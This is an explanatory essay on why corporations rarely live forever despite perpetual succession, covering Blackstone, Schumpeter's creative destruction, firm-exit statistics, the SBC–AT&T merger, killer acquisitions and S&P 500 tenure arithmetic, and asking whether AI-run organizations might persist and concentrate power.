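# Firm mortality, creative destruction and whether AI-run organizations could persist indefinitely

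## Why companies can live forever in law but rarely do in practice

A corporation is an organization that the law treats as a person, separate from the people who own it, manage it or work for it. It can hold property, make contracts and go to court under its own name. It also has no natural lifespan. When shareholders die or sell their shares, or directors retire, the corporation keeps the same property, debts and contracts. In practice, though, most companies disappear within decades because they go bankrupt, a rival buys them, or their owners decide to close. Economists call any such disappearance an exit.

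The mortality of firms matters to politics as well as business because it seems to limit private power. If even the largest companies eventually fall, nobody can use one to dominate a society forever. But that reassurance comes from experience with organizations run and staffed by people. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may come to manage some organizations and do most of their work, and it is unclear whether those organizations would die off at the same rate.

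### A person that never dies

Corporations can outlive their members through what lawyers call perpetual succession, in which new members replace old ones indefinitely while the legal person stays the same. William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), for generations the standard survey of English common law, explains its purpose. Personal rights end when the person dies. If a donor gives land to twenty scholars for the support of learning, and they have no corporate status, they must draw up a new transfer whenever the membership changes to keep the land in use for that purpose. They also cannot make rules that bind one another, and if somebody attacks their privileges, it is unclear which of them has the right to defend the group. Incorporation removes these difficulties because the law then counts all past, present and future members as one person, "a person that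 never dies". Blackstone compares it with the Thames, which is still the same river though its water changes every instant.

A corporation can outlive its members because its positions last, but somebody has to keep filling them. Blackstone notes that every corporation of several members has an implied power to elect replacements for those who die or leave. If its constitution gives it a head, as a college has a warden, it can do nothing while that post is empty except appoint a successor. A single officeholder can also be a corporation. An English parson was one, so that the church's land and tithes passed to the next parson rather than to the dead man's heirs. In law, the parson of the day was the same person as his predecessor seven centuries earlier.

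Blackstone calls the dissolution of a corporation its "civil death" and lists four ways it can happen: an act of Parliament, the natural death of all the members, surrender of the charter to the king (which he describes as a kind of suicide), and forfeiture of the charter for neglecting or abusing it.

American judges and legislators adopted the idea. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), Chief Justice John Marshall listed "immortality" and "individuality" among a corporation's most important properties, in a passage reprinted on timboucher.ca. Few businesses had these properties at the time, because most American states treated incorporation as a privilege before the late nineteenth century, according to Open Casebook's *The Delaware General Corporation Law*. A legislature had to pass an act for each business, and it usually did so for infrastructure such as canals. Today, the Delaware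 Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, gives every corporation perpetual succession unless its founding certificate states a limited period. It also gives every corporation the power to wind itself up.

The law lets a company outlive its members, but it doesn't protect the company from other causes of failure, such as a lack of customers or unpaid debts. Blackstone claimed only that the life of a corporation "may endure for ever".

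Lawmakers recognized early that an owner that never dies might accumulate too much. Blackstone describes a long series of English statutes, from Magna Carta to his own century, that restricted land purchases by corporations, which needed a licence from the king and sometimes more. Such purchases were called mortmain, from the Latin for "dead hand". The concern was presumably that a mortal owner's land changes hands at least once a lifetime, while land owned by a college or an abbey may never do so. The statutes limited what corporations could acquire but did not try to limit how long they could exist.

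### Creative destruction

The best-known account of why companies rarely live forever, though the law allows it, comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (first edition 1942, third edition 1950). He saw capitalism as a process of constant change, driven by new goods, new methods of production and transport, new markets and new ways of organizing a business. Each of these builds something and ruins something older, so he named the process creative destruction and described it as a "perennial gale" in which every firm has to live. He thought his colleagues studied capitalism as if it stood still. When they saw high prices and restricted output in an industry with a few large firms, they asked how those firms divided up the market. Schumpeter thought the important question was how such structures arise and perish.

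Schumpeter uses an example from retailing to show why a rival with a better method threatens a firm's existence, while one with a slightly lower price only reduces its profits. Several small shops in a neighbourhood compete on service and atmosphere but never on price. When more shops open, each has fewer customers, so the owners tacitly agree to raise their prices, which drives away still more custom. An economist who looked only at this stage would conclude that more competition had made everyone worse off. But the competition that decides the shops' fate comes from department stores, chain stores, mail-order houses and supermarkets, which Schumpeter says are bound to destroy the old arrangement sooner or later.

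A firm that is alone in its market may still behave as if it had competitors, because it knows that a new product could appear. Schumpeter expected this threat to push firms towards competitive behaviour in many cases, "though not in all". He concluded that, outside public utilities, a single seller can usually win its position and hold it for decades only if it does not act like a monopolist, and that a monopoly in manufacturing is in general "no cushion to sleep on". He also remarked that in the prosperous 1920s about half of American business corporations ran at a loss, made no profit, or made too little to have justified the effort if anyone had foreseen it.

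Schumpeter argues mainly from cases such as the shops and from their logic, and he gives no rate at which leading firms fall. People often apply his argument more broadly than he does. He sets out to show that large firms with market power do not hold back total output in the long run. He does not try to show that they cannot gain influence over governments or over the people who depend on them. He also grants that monopoly power can last if "public authority" supports it, so a company strong enough to obtain that support is partly protected from creative destruction.

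Creative destruction, as Schumpeter describes it, does not favour small firms and is compatible with one giant replacing another. He counts very large enterprises among the innovations that drive it, and gives the old Standard Oil Company as one of his examples of a business that reorganized an industry. He defends many of these firms' restrictive practices, arguing that nobody would make long-range investments without some protection, and compares the practices to brakes, which allow cars to travel faster. He concedes that a cartel system covering the whole economy might sabotage all progress, and says that his argument is not a case against state regulation.

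### The reassuring argument, and a worry about it

Put together, perpetual succession and creative destruction suggest an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. A private organization's power lasts no longer than the organization does, or no longer than its lead over its rivals.
2. Competition, together with the organization's own failings, ends that lead, usually within decades.
3. When the organization falls, the power it held goes back to people at large.

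If all of this holds, private power is always temporary, and a society can tolerate a dominant company because its dominance will pass. Schumpeter partly supports the claim that firms eventually lose their lead. But he also writes that profit and loss select which families rise into the business class and which drop out of it, so the holders of wealth change while the class itself remains.

The worry about AI is that a company's lead might no longer end. Many familiar reasons for firms' decline involve their staff: founders grow old, managers defend the methods that made their careers, and experienced workers take their knowledge with them when they leave. An organization without human staff might avoid some of that, though its rivals can have AI staff too. In 2025 the management consultancy BCG imagined an "AI-only firm" in which a decision at the top takes effect at once among all the firm's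 AI agents, without resistance. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, the economists Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs point out that what an AI model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so another machine can acquire this knowledge by copying them, without anyone having to explain it. Both works are speculative. The economists explicitly set aside how likely their scenario is, and they leave open whether it would favour established companies or newcomers.

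An AI-run organization here means one in which AI systems do the management and most of the work, whoever legally owns it. This definition is looser than BCG's, which allows no human employees, and it leaves out ownership because the law already settles part of that question. According to BCG, no jurisdiction recognizes an AI system as a legal person, so humans would still have to found such a firm, sign for it and carry the legal duties of its directors. BCG found no true AI-only firm in 2025. The closest public trials of 2026, including a San Francisco shop managed by an AI agent, were still losing money and needed people to step in, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The start-up that owns the shop formally employs its human workers, and people at the start-up reviewed and carried out the agent's decision to dismiss one of those workers, according to News Anyway's *Luna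 AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

A Delaware company already has perpetual succession and would still have it if an AI system managed it, so AI would not extend a company's legal life. In practice, though, AI might change a company's ability to keep filling positions and finding customers decade after decade.

### Survival, power and who gains at the end

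Both the reassuring argument and the worry combine three questions that have separate answers: whether the organization survives, whether its power grows, and, when it ends, who gets what it had.

An organization can last for a long time without gaining much power. The English parson's corporation could last for seven hundred years and end with what it had at the start: a church, a house, some land and the tithes of one parish. An AI-run organization could similarly persist as a minor body that nobody has a reason to close. Evidence that AI-run organizations last longer than human ones would therefore be only part of the case for alarm.

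Power can be real even when it is brief. Schumpeter mentions the village grocer on the Ohio who becomes a true monopolist for a few hours or days during a flood. An organization that controlled something essential for five years could do harm that outlasts it. Using power aggressively can also shorten an organization's life. If Schumpeter is right that a single seller keeps its position for decades by not exploiting it, then some organizations last because they hold back, while those that press every advantage attract the rivals or regulators that end them. Whether an AI-run organization would hold back depends on its goals and its owners' instructions, and can't be inferred from its expected lifespan.

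The least examined assumption in the reassuring argument is about who gains when a corporation ends. Blackstone's rules for dissolution show how much this depends on arrangements unrelated to competition. When a corporation dissolved, its land was supposed to return to whoever had granted it, or to that person's heirs, and all debts to it and from it lapsed. But when the monasteries were dissolved, statutes gave their lands to Henry VIII instead of the founders' heirs, which Blackstone thought injurious to both private and public rights. Some of the longest-lived and richest organizations in England ended within a few years, and the immediate winner was the king, the one party in the country already stronger than they were.

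When a supermarket ruins the neighbourhood shops, their customers go to the supermarket. Schumpeter would say that shoppers gain in the long run through lower prices and better goods, and he may well be right. But cheaper groceries don't give shoppers a say in how the supermarket behaves, and the shopkeepers, who had a little economic independence, now have less. If AI-run organizations one day replace each other in the same way, each of them could be mortal while the people outside became steadily less able to influence any of them.

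## What counts as the death of a firm

When a supermarket drives nearby shops out of business, it is clear which firms have died, but the death of a large company is often harder to identify. A company can leave the stock exchange while its factories, staff and products carry on under another owner. It can also keep a famous name after another company's managers have taken charge. Studies of firm mortality tend to count most of these events as deaths, which is reasonable for many purposes but misleading if the question is what happens to the firm's power.

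### The ways a firm can disappear

Bankruptcy is a court procedure for firms that cannot pay their debts, and a firm can survive it. In a reorganization, the firm keeps operating while a court supervises new terms with its creditors, who often end up owning it. Liquidation is closer to death, because the firm sells everything, pays its creditors what it can and stops existing as a legal person. The owners of a solvent firm can also choose liquidation.

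Delisting ends only the trading of a firm's shares on an exchange. A firm may delist because another firm buys it, because the exchange removes it for breaking listing rules, such as a minimum share price, or, rarely, because it chooses to leave (Doidge, Karolyi and colleagues, 2025, *Are there too Few Publicly Listed Firms in the US?*). When a firm goes private, a small group of buyers, often an investment fund, buys out the public shareholders.

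| Event | Assets | Staff | Brand | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy with reorganization | Mostly stay with the firm | Many stay, though cuts are common | Usually continues | Creditors often replace shareholders |
| Liquidation | Go to one or more buyers | Lose their jobs unless a buyer rehires them | Is for sale like any other asset | Ends, or passes to whoever buys the business |
| Acquisition | Pass to the buyer, with the debts | Stay or leave, partly as the buyer decides | Continues or disappears, as the buyer decides | Passes to the buyer |
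| Delisting | No direct change | No direct change | No direct change | Depends on the cause |
| Going private | Stay with the firm | Mostly stay at first | Usually continues | Passes from many shareholders to a few |
| Renaming | No change | No change | Changes | No change |

Some cases don't fit a single category. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese firm founded in AD 578 and reputedly the oldest company in the world, went into liquidation in 2006, but another company, Takamatsu, bought its assets.

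### What ends listed companies

The largest count of the causes of firm death comes from *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015), which covers more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. It uses Compustat, a database of company accounts, and counts a firm as dead from the year it stopped reporting sales, whatever the reason.

| Cause of exit, 1950–2009 | Share of exits |
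|---|---|
| Merger with another firm, or purchase by one | 45.1% |
| Recorded only as "other" | 28.0% |
| Recorded only as "unlisted" | 15.2% |
| Bankruptcy | 4.5% |
| Liquidation | 3.5% |
| Taken private | 2.8% |
| Reverse acquisitions, leveraged buyouts and changes of format | 0.4% each |

Bankruptcy and liquidation together account for 8% of listed companies' exits, while mergers and acquisitions account for more than five times as many. The true share of failures is uncertain because many exits are classed as "other" or "unlisted". If all of those firms had failed, failures would make up about half of all exits.

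*Comparing long-term value creation after biotech and non-biotech IPOs, 1997–2016* uses a smaller sample and leaves fewer exits unexplained. It follows 638 companies that went public in those years, half of them in biotechnology. By the end of 2016, 224 had left the stock market. Other firms had bought 185 of them, 18 had gone bankrupt or into liquidation, and 21 had left for other reasons, such as going private. Acquisitions therefore made up about 83% of the exits, and outright failures again made up about 8%. These were recently listed firms, many in an industry where selling the company is a normal goal, so the proportions may not hold for old industrial companies.

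Daepp and colleagues warn that a death in their data need not be a failure, and that acquired firms often persist in some form inside others. They found almost no recorded deaths before 1975, probably because the database left out many firms that had disappeared early, so the table mostly describes the decades after that. Their well-known estimate that half of listed firms disappear within about a decade comes from the same data. The Santa Fe Institute (2015), where several of the researchers worked, publicized it as a finding about how fast firms "die off", but it is better understood as an estimate of how long a company stays independent and on the stock market.

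*On the Mortality of Companies*, a study of British data, also counts both takeovers and bankruptcies as deaths. It covers 53 companies that dropped out of the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London market, between 1984 and 2021. The paper notes, however, that a takeover might resemble the "death" of a caterpillar as it becomes a butterfly. That comparison suits some mergers, but in others the acquired company is destroyed.

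### Which AT&T died?

In November 2005 the American telephone company SBC Communications bought AT&T Corp. and took its name. AT&T had run most of the country's telephone system until 1984, when it gave up its local telephone companies to settle an antitrust suit. SBC was one of the resulting regional companies, known as the "Baby Bells", which explains the title of domain-b's *Baby Bell SBC acquires AT&T* (2005).

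The merger is described in AT&T's *Form 8-K* (2005), a notice that listed companies must file with the US securities regulator after major events. SBC set up an empty subsidiary and merged it into AT&T Corp., which became a wholly owned part of SBC. AT&T Corp.'s shareholders exchanged each share for about 0.78 of an SBC share. In total they received some 632 million shares, worth about $15.3 billion and equal to 16% of the combined company. On the same day SBC renamed itself AT&T Inc.

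It is hard to say which firm died, because the answer depends on what one follows:

- On the stock exchange, AT&T Corp. died. Its shares, which had traded under the symbol T, left the New York Stock Exchange.
- SBC's name died, and on 1 December its shares began trading as T, so customers and investors saw AT&T carry on.
- Neither legal person died in 2005. SBC's continued under its new name, and AT&T Corp. survived as a subsidiary until 1 May 2024, when the parent merged it into another subsidiary, as AT&T had told Missouri's utility regulator it would.
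- Control went to SBC. The board grew to 18 members, only three of them from AT&T Corp. One was its chief executive, David Dorman, who became president of the combined company but expected to resign after a short transition.

AT&T Corp. brought a substantial business to its 2005 merger with SBC. Its 2004 revenue was $30.5 billion against SBC's $40.7 billion, though it had only 39,500 employees to SBC's 157,600 (Converge Digest, 2005). After the merger, the people who had run AT&T Corp. held a sixth of the board seats. For anyone interested in power, control is the most useful test of whether a firm has died. By that test, AT&T Corp. ended as an independent organization in 2005, and today's AT&T is SBC. Someone who followed the name would instead conclude that AT&T had survived.

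### Failure, success or the absorption of a rival

AT&T Corp. was probably in some trouble when SBC bought it. After the deal, the credit-rating agency DBRS raised its rating of most of AT&T's debt from BB (high), just below investment grade, to BBB (high), comfortably within it. But AT&T's shareholders still received more than $15 billion in stock, whereas a bankrupt firm's shareholders usually lose nearly everything. SBC also took on roughly $6 billion of AT&T's net debt.

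According to *Does patenting always help new firm survival?*, an early study of the cotton textile industry by Schary ranked the outcomes for firms, with survival first, then merger, then exit without failure, and failure last. Later researchers have mostly treated mergers, voluntary liquidations and bankruptcies as separate routes with different causes. A merger can be a rescue for one firm and the founders' original plan for another, so an acquisition alone is weak evidence of how well a company was doing.

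Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) argue in *Killer Acquisitions* that established companies sometimes buy innovative firms to stop their projects. Suppose a start-up is developing a drug that would compete with one an established company already sells. The established company has less reason than the start-up to finish the new drug, because many sales of the new drug would replace sales of its own. It may also stand to lose more from competition than the start-up would gain, in which case it can profitably pay the start-up's full value and shut the project down.

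One example is Questcor, which had a US monopoly on a type of hormone drug used for infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition authority, later accused Questcor of thwarting a challenge to its monopoly.

To find out whether this happens regularly, Cunningham and colleagues followed 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 firms started between 1989 and 2010. Their database tracked each project regardless of who owned it, so they could compare its progress before and after a sale. They called an acquisition "overlapping" if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition through the same biological mechanism. About 22% of projects changed hands through an acquisition, and nearly a quarter of those went to an overlapping buyer.

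After the sale, projects with overlapping buyers were 23.4% less likely to show any development activity in a given year than projects with other buyers. The gap was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs and in cases where the buyer's own patent had years left, which is where a new competitor would cost the buyer most.

The researchers tested several innocent explanations. The effect was larger among targets with a single project, which counts against the idea that buyers took over firms with many projects and kept the best. Only 22% of the acquired firms' inventors went on to work for the buyer, and those inventors then patented less than before, which suggests that buyers weren't after the scientists. The projects weren't already failing either, since overlapping targets showed no earlier decline in development and did not sell for less than other targets. This evidence compares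 one kind of target with another, though, and doesn't establish that acquired firms in general are healthy.

Buyers also seem to have known that regulators might object. Overlapping deals bunched just below the size at which American law required companies to notify the authorities in advance, while other deals did not. Among acquisitions within 5% of that threshold, firms eventually launched 1.8% of the drugs from deals below it and 9.1% of those from deals above it.

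To estimate how common killer acquisitions are, the researchers assumed that overlapping deals come in two kinds: some that kill the project for certain, and others that treat it as an ordinary buyer would. Projects with ordinary buyers showed activity in 17.5% of years and those with overlapping buyers in 13.4%. If *n* is the share of killers among overlapping deals, then

13.4% = (1 − *n*) × 17.5%,

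which gives *n* ≈ 23.4%. Overlapping deals were 22.7% of the total, so about 5.3% of all acquisitions were killers, or 46 a year. With projects that nobody acquired as the benchmark, the figure rises to 7.4%, or 63 a year. A stricter calculation, based only on projects that never showed activity again, gives a minimum of 29 a year.

All these figures depend on inferring a motive from a pattern, and they come from one industry, in which a patent ties a product closely to its owner. The total effect on the public is also unclear, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, because the hope of selling to a large company may encourage people to found start-ups. By their estimate, more than nine in ten acquisitions were not killer acquisitions. But their finding weakens Schumpeter's point that the threat of new products disciplines even a lone seller, because a company has less to fear from a new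 product if it can buy it while it is still in the laboratory. Mortality statistics would count the start-up's disappearance as turnover.

### Why the United States has fewer listed companies

Acquisitions have helped shrink the US stock market, which fell from a peak of 8,025 listed companies in 1996 to 4,102 in 2012. In *The U.S. listing gap*, Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2017) compared the number of US listings with the number predicted from other countries with similar income and investor protection. They attributed 46% of the shortfall to a high rate of delisting, which they traced to an unusual number of acquisitions, and 54% to a lack of new listings. According to the World Economic Forum's *What explains the decline in US public corporations?* (2015), a summary of their research, the buyers were mainly other listed companies rather than private equity funds, which buy firms with money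 pooled from investors.

The 2025 update extends the count to 2023, when there were 4,315 listed companies, slightly more than in 2012. The estimated shortfall grew from about 5,400 firms to 7,162, more slowly than in the early 2000s. Mergers remained the most common reason for delisting in almost every year, but near the end of the period more companies were removed for breaking the listing rules, as many that had listed during the boom of 2020 and 2021 performed badly.

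The number of listed companies fell by 46% between its 1996 peak and 2023, but their total market value almost tripled after inflation, to about $49 trillion. The average listed company was worth $2.05 billion in 1996 and $11.35 billion in 2023, both in 2023 dollars.

Economists disagree about whether the fall in American listings is a real decline. Eckbo and Lithell (2022) argue that a firm bought by a listed company has not really left the stock market, because its business is still listed as part of the buyer. When they adjusted the count for such firms, both the fall and the gap with other countries disappeared. According to the related paper *Follow the assets*, the American decline largely reflects assets moving from one listed firm to another, while declines elsewhere took assets off the public markets.

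Both sides could be right, because they are counting different things. An investor who wants a share in American business can still buy most of what was there before. But if two listed companies merge, one board decides what two boards used to decide separately, and adjusting the count doesn't change that.

### Where the power goes

When one firm acquires another, the buyer usually gets the right to direct the acquired firm's assets, set its staff's terms and decide which of its products continue. If the buyer is already large, control becomes more concentrated. The reassuring argument therefore fails for most acquisitions, because it assumes that a fallen organization's power returns to people at large.

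Some dispersal does happen. Most of the inventors in the drug study went to work for someone other than the buyer, and presumably took some of their knowledge with them. The sellers usually keep their wealth, or even a stake in the buyer, as AT&T Corp.'s shareholders did with 16%. But a stake of that size spread over many shareholders gives none of them much influence, so ownership can stay dispersed while control is pooled.

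Going private also leaves fewer people in control. Doidge and colleagues report that, in almost every year after 2003, private entities with no operating business of their own made more than 20% of acquisitions of listed companies. These deals don't necessarily make any industry more concentrated, but they move decisions from companies that must report regularly to the public to companies that mostly don't have to.

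It is still uncertain how much mergers have added to the power of the largest companies. Doidge and colleagues note that companies can also come to dominate a market by being better than their rivals, and that economists have not agreed on whether the fall in listings has made the United States worse off. An acquisition in an unrelated industry gives the buyer more money and staff but may not give it more power over prices.

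The 1984 breakup did divide control of AT&T, but it resulted from a government lawsuit, not from competition or decline. In October 2005 the Federal Communications Commission approved SBC's purchase of AT&T Corp. On the same day it let Verizon, another descendant of the Baby Bells, buy MCI, AT&T Corp.'s old long-distance rival (FCC 2005). AT&T Corp. and MCI, two of the best-known names in American telephony, thus lost their independence to companies that the breakup had created.

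## How quickly the largest companies are replaced

People who argue that corporate giants don't last usually cite turnover in rankings of large companies. When SBC bought AT&T Corp., for example, another company took AT&T Corp.'s place on every ranking of large American companies. Most of their numbers come from two lists. The S&P 500 is a stock-market index of about 500 large US companies, which a committee at the financial firm Standard & Poor's selects and updates. The Fortune 500 is *Fortune* magazine's annual ranking of American companies by revenue. A company's tenure is the number of years it stays on such a list.

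### How consultants calculate tenure

The consultancy Innosight produced the most widely quoted figures. In its 2016 report it put the average tenure of S&P 500 companies at 33 years in 1965 and 20 years in 1990, and forecast 14 years by 2026.

These numbers look like the result of noting when each company joined and left. They almost certainly come from a simpler calculation, which Foster and Kaplan use in *Creative Destruction* (2001):

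average tenure = companies on the list ÷ companies replaced each year

In the 1920s and 1930s, about 1.5% of the companies in a 90-company forerunner of the S&P 500 were replaced each year. Foster and Kaplan concluded that a member could expect to stay for more than 65 years. By 1998, close to 10% of the S&P 500 was replaced each year, which implied a stay of ten years.

The result is a projection of how long the average company would stay if the current rate of turnover never changed, but that rate varies widely from year to year. *Long-Term Returns on the Original S&P 500 Companies* (Siegel and Schwartz, 2006) counts 60 additions to the index in 1976, which implies a tenure of about 8 years, and 8 in 1977, which implies 62 years. Most of the difference arose because Standard & Poor's changed the make-up of the index in 1976 and added 40 financial companies together. Innosight reduces such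 jumps by averaging over seven years.

The best-known figure in the series is a tenure of 61 years in 1958, which Value Investing World (2014) repeats from Innosight, along with 25 years for 1980 and 18 for 2012. The formula gives 61 years if about eight companies leave each year. The companies in the index in 1958 cannot have been there that long, because the index began in 1926 with 90 companies and Standard & Poor's expanded it to 500 on 1 March 1957.

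Many writers have mistaken the projection for historical data. Solis writes in *This is how the smartest companies are leading the tech (r)evolution* that the companies in the index in 1958 had already been there for 61 years on average. Imperial College London gives the same numbers as the companies' average age. Even McKinsey's introduction to an extract from Foster and Kaplan states that companies on the original 90-company list stayed on it for an average of 65 years. For that to be true, nearly all of them would have had to stay on the list into the 1990s.

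### The forecasts and the 2026 figure

Average tenure in the S&P 500 has so far been longer than forecast. Foster and Kaplan expected about ten years by the end of 2020, but Statista's *Average company lifespan on Standard and Poor's 500 Index* gives just over 21 years for that year. Innosight's 2018 report, which the blog post *Declining Corporate Longevity* (2018) summarizes, put tenure at 24 years in 2016. This was higher than the 18 years in its 2012 report, but Innosight nevertheless forecast a fall to 12 years by 2027.

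The 2021 edition, on the website of the consultancy Huron, gave a more cautious forecast of 15 to 20 years' tenure during the 2020s. It reports that 20 companies left the index in 2018, 20 in 2019 and 18 in 2020, which implies a tenure of 25 to 28 years. Siegel and Schwartz also found an average of about 20 a year from 1957 to 2003. To bring tenure down to 14 years, Standard & Poor's would have to replace about 36 companies a year.

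Some recent charts nevertheless show average tenure falling steadily to 2026. *Average tenure of companies in the S&P 500 index keeps declining*, a chart from the investment firm Apollo, shows a fall from 61 years in 1958 to 18 in 2012 and 15 in 2026. Apollo's only listed sources are Innosight reports, the newest from 2021, so the 2026 value cannot be a measurement and is probably the low end of the 2021 forecast. The chart also has no values between 2012 and 2026. Including them would have shown a rise to 24 years in 2016 and a partial fall to 21 in 2020.

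*Why corporate lifespans are shrinking* (IMD, 2026), an article by the economist John Kay, opens by claiming, without a source, that the average S&P 500 company now lasts under 20 years.

### Why current members stay longer than the average

Even a correct figure for average tenure is easy to misread. Suppose a list has 500 places and 22 companies leave each year. Each year, the companies on the list add 500 years to their combined tenure, one for each place. If the list is stable over the long run, the 22 companies that leave each year must have a combined tenure of about 500 years, so they stayed for an average of 500 ÷ 22, or about 23 years.

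Today's members will stay longer than that, averaging about 45 years from joining to leaving if every company faces the same risk of leaving each year. This is because a company that stays for 60 years is on the list for thirty times as many days as one that stays for two, so it is much more likely to be there on any given day.

The effect is clearer on a list with only two places. Suppose one company holds the first place for a century, while a new company takes the second every year. Over that century, 101 companies appear on the list, with an average tenure of about two years. But on any given day, the two companies listed have total tenures of 100 years and one year, which average about 50 years.

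In the 500-company example, a constant risk of leaving means that a current member can expect to stay another 23 years, however long it has already been there. The average current member has already been there for about 23 years, so the full tenures of current members average about 45 years. In general, this average equals the average squared tenure of all companies that join, divided by their average tenure. It is the same as the ordinary average if every company stays equally long, twice as large if the risk is constant, and larger still if some companies are much safer than others.

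The 23-year figure describes the typical company that passes through the list. The 45-year figure matters more to someone worried about the power of today's largest companies, because it measures how long those companies will have been on the list when they drop off it.

The same arithmetic casts doubt on Innosight's 2012 warning that 75% of the S&P 500 would be replaced by 2027 if the rate at the time continued. With an average tenure of 18 years and a constant risk of removal, fewer than 60% of the members would be replaced in 15 years. Innosight may have added up the yearly replacements, but some of the companies replaced would have joined after 2012.

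### Reasons for leaving a list

Only 53 companies appeared on the Fortune 500 in both 1955 and 2018, according to *Only 53 US Companies Have Been on the Fortune 500 since 1955* (2018). Its publisher, the Foundation for Economic Education, promotes free markets and credits creative destruction for the turnover. Mind Matters (2021) reports that only 17 of the 100 largest companies of 1955 were still in the top 100 in 2020, but argues that new technology had little to do with it, since American productivity growth has been slowing for decades. Slowing productivity growth doesn't explain why any particular company dropped out, but companies do leave these lists for many reasons other than losing to a better product.

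Stangler and Arbesman (2012), in *What Does Fortune 500 Turnover Mean?*, found that the median number of companies replaced in the Fortune 500 each year rose from 29 in 1955–1993 to 39 in 1995–2011. *Fortune* ranked only industrial companies until 1994, when it changed its rules to include banks, insurers, retailers and other service businesses. Some of the increase therefore probably reflects a wider and more volatile mix of companies.

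Stangler and Arbesman also found that many companies leave the list and return, and that each departure adds to turnover. Over about fifty years, 248 companies came and went twice, and one did so 14 times. They concluded that turnover on the list is an unreliable economic indicator, though they accept that it has risen since 1980.

A company can also drop out of the S&P 500 because others grow faster. In 2018 a company needed a market value of about $6 billion to stay in the index, and that threshold moves with the market. The department-store chains Nordstrom, Macy's and Kohl's left the index during the pandemic but stayed in business.

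Mergers also remove healthy companies, as the causes of exit among listed firms suggest. Siegel and Schwartz found that 125 of the original 500 members of the S&P 500 still existed as separate listed companies at the end of 2003, 94 of them in the index. Only 30 had gone bankrupt or into state ownership, while 74 had gone private. Other companies had absorbed most of the rest. For example, General Foods, National Dairy Products, Standard Brands, California Packing and Thatcher Glass had all become part of the tobacco company Philip Morris by 2000. These count as five departures in turnover figures, although control of the businesses passed to a company already on the list.

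Leaving the index wasn't necessarily bad for shareholders. An investor who bought the original 500 in 1957 and kept every share received in mergers and spin-offs earned 11.4% a year, against 10.85% for the updated index. Foster and Kaplan had claimed the old companies performed worse, but Siegel and Schwartz say they confused a company's market value with its shareholders' returns. Market value is probably the better guide to a company's power, and by that measure the old companies did lose ground. In 2003, the 125 survivors were worth only 31% as much as the whole index.

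### The giants of 1912

In 1890 Alfred Marshall compared firms to trees in a forest and wrote that "sooner or later age tells on them all". By 1910 he had changed his mind about the largest firms, which he thought often stagnated but did not readily die. Hannah (1999), in *Marshall's "Trees" and the Global "Forest"*, tested this by following the world's 100 largest mining and manufacturing firms of 1912 up to 1995. Starting with the largest firms of 1912 avoids survivorship bias, since a study that started with today's famous survivors would suggest that giants usually last.

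Of the world's 100 largest companies in 1912, 48 had disappeared by 1995 and 52 survived in some independent form. Only 28 were larger than in 1912, after adjusting for the rise in American share prices, and 19 were still among the world's 100 largest. Some 29 had been through bankruptcy, nationalization, a major breakup or something similar. The median firm ended up at 40% of its 1912 size, counting acquired firms at their sale price.

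A quarter of the giant firms of 1912 disappeared within 33 years, but it took more than 80 years for nearly half to disappear. Ordinary English companies of the 1880s had a half-life of about seven years. The 1912 firms were on average about 275 times as large, but their half-life was only about 12 times as long.

Some firms also reappeared after being absorbed by others. Two German combines, IG Farben and Vereinigte Stahlwerke, absorbed half of the German giants in the 1920s. After the Second World War both combines broke up, so more of the 1912 firms existed in 1950 than in 1945.

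British giants were the most likely to stay on top, with 47% still in the top 100 in 1995, compared with 17% of American ones. Hannah suggests that free trade had already exposed them to world competition, while tariffs sheltered their American rivals, but he admits the group is small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

The table compares his result with other starting groups, including *Forbes* magazine's 1917 list of the 100 largest American companies, which Foster and Kaplan describe. The last column shows how long it would take half of each group to leave at a steady rate.

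| Starting group | Still on the list | Average loss per year | Half-life on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's 100 largest industrial firms, 1912 (Hannah) | 19% in 1995 | 2.0% | 35 years |
| Forbes 100, 1917 (Foster and Kaplan) | 18% in 1987 | 2.4% | 28 years |
| Fortune 100, 1955 (Mind Matters) | 17% in 2020 | 2.7% | 25 years |
| Fortune 500, 1955 (FEE) | 11% in 2018 | 3.5% | 19 years |
| S&P 500, 1957 (Siegel and Schwartz) | 19% in 2003 | 3.5% | 19 years |

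The groups aren't strictly comparable, since they cover different kinds of company ranked by different measures. If the weakest companies leave first, the average rate of loss also looks lower over a longer period. Even so, a tenure of 14 years would imply a half-life of about ten, and every group in the table had a half-life of roughly twice that or more.

Foster and Kaplan found only 74 original members of the S&P 500 left in 1997, fewer than Siegel and Schwartz found for 2003. The difference probably comes from how each pair treated companies that had merged or changed their names.

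The rate of replacement also varies over time. Louçã and Mendonça (2002), in *Steady change*, examined the 200 largest American manufacturers over the twentieth century to see how much the group changed and whether the changes fitted the theory that new technologies arrive in long waves. According to Foster and Kaplan, turnover in the S&P index sped up in the 1960s, slowed in the 1970s and sped up again in the 1980s. Stangler and Arbesman likewise suggest that departures from the Fortune 500 cluster in particular periods and industries.

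Companies can also be old without having been on a list of the largest for long. Ma, Pugsley and colleagues (2025) show in *Superstar Firms through the Generations* that the leading American manufacturers of the 1910s, 1950s and 2010s mostly date from around 1900, even though turnover among the leaders was substantial. In their model, this happens because a generation of firms adopted a new technology suited to large-scale production and then improved by using it. They found no comparable generation in retail or wholesale.

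### Has the risk of exit risen?

In *Die Another Day* (2015), a report from BCG's research institute, Reeves and Pueschel claim that public companies are "perishing sooner than ever". They studied about 35,000 companies listed in the United States since 1950 and found that a company's chance of leaving the stock market within five years rose from 5% to 32% in half a century.

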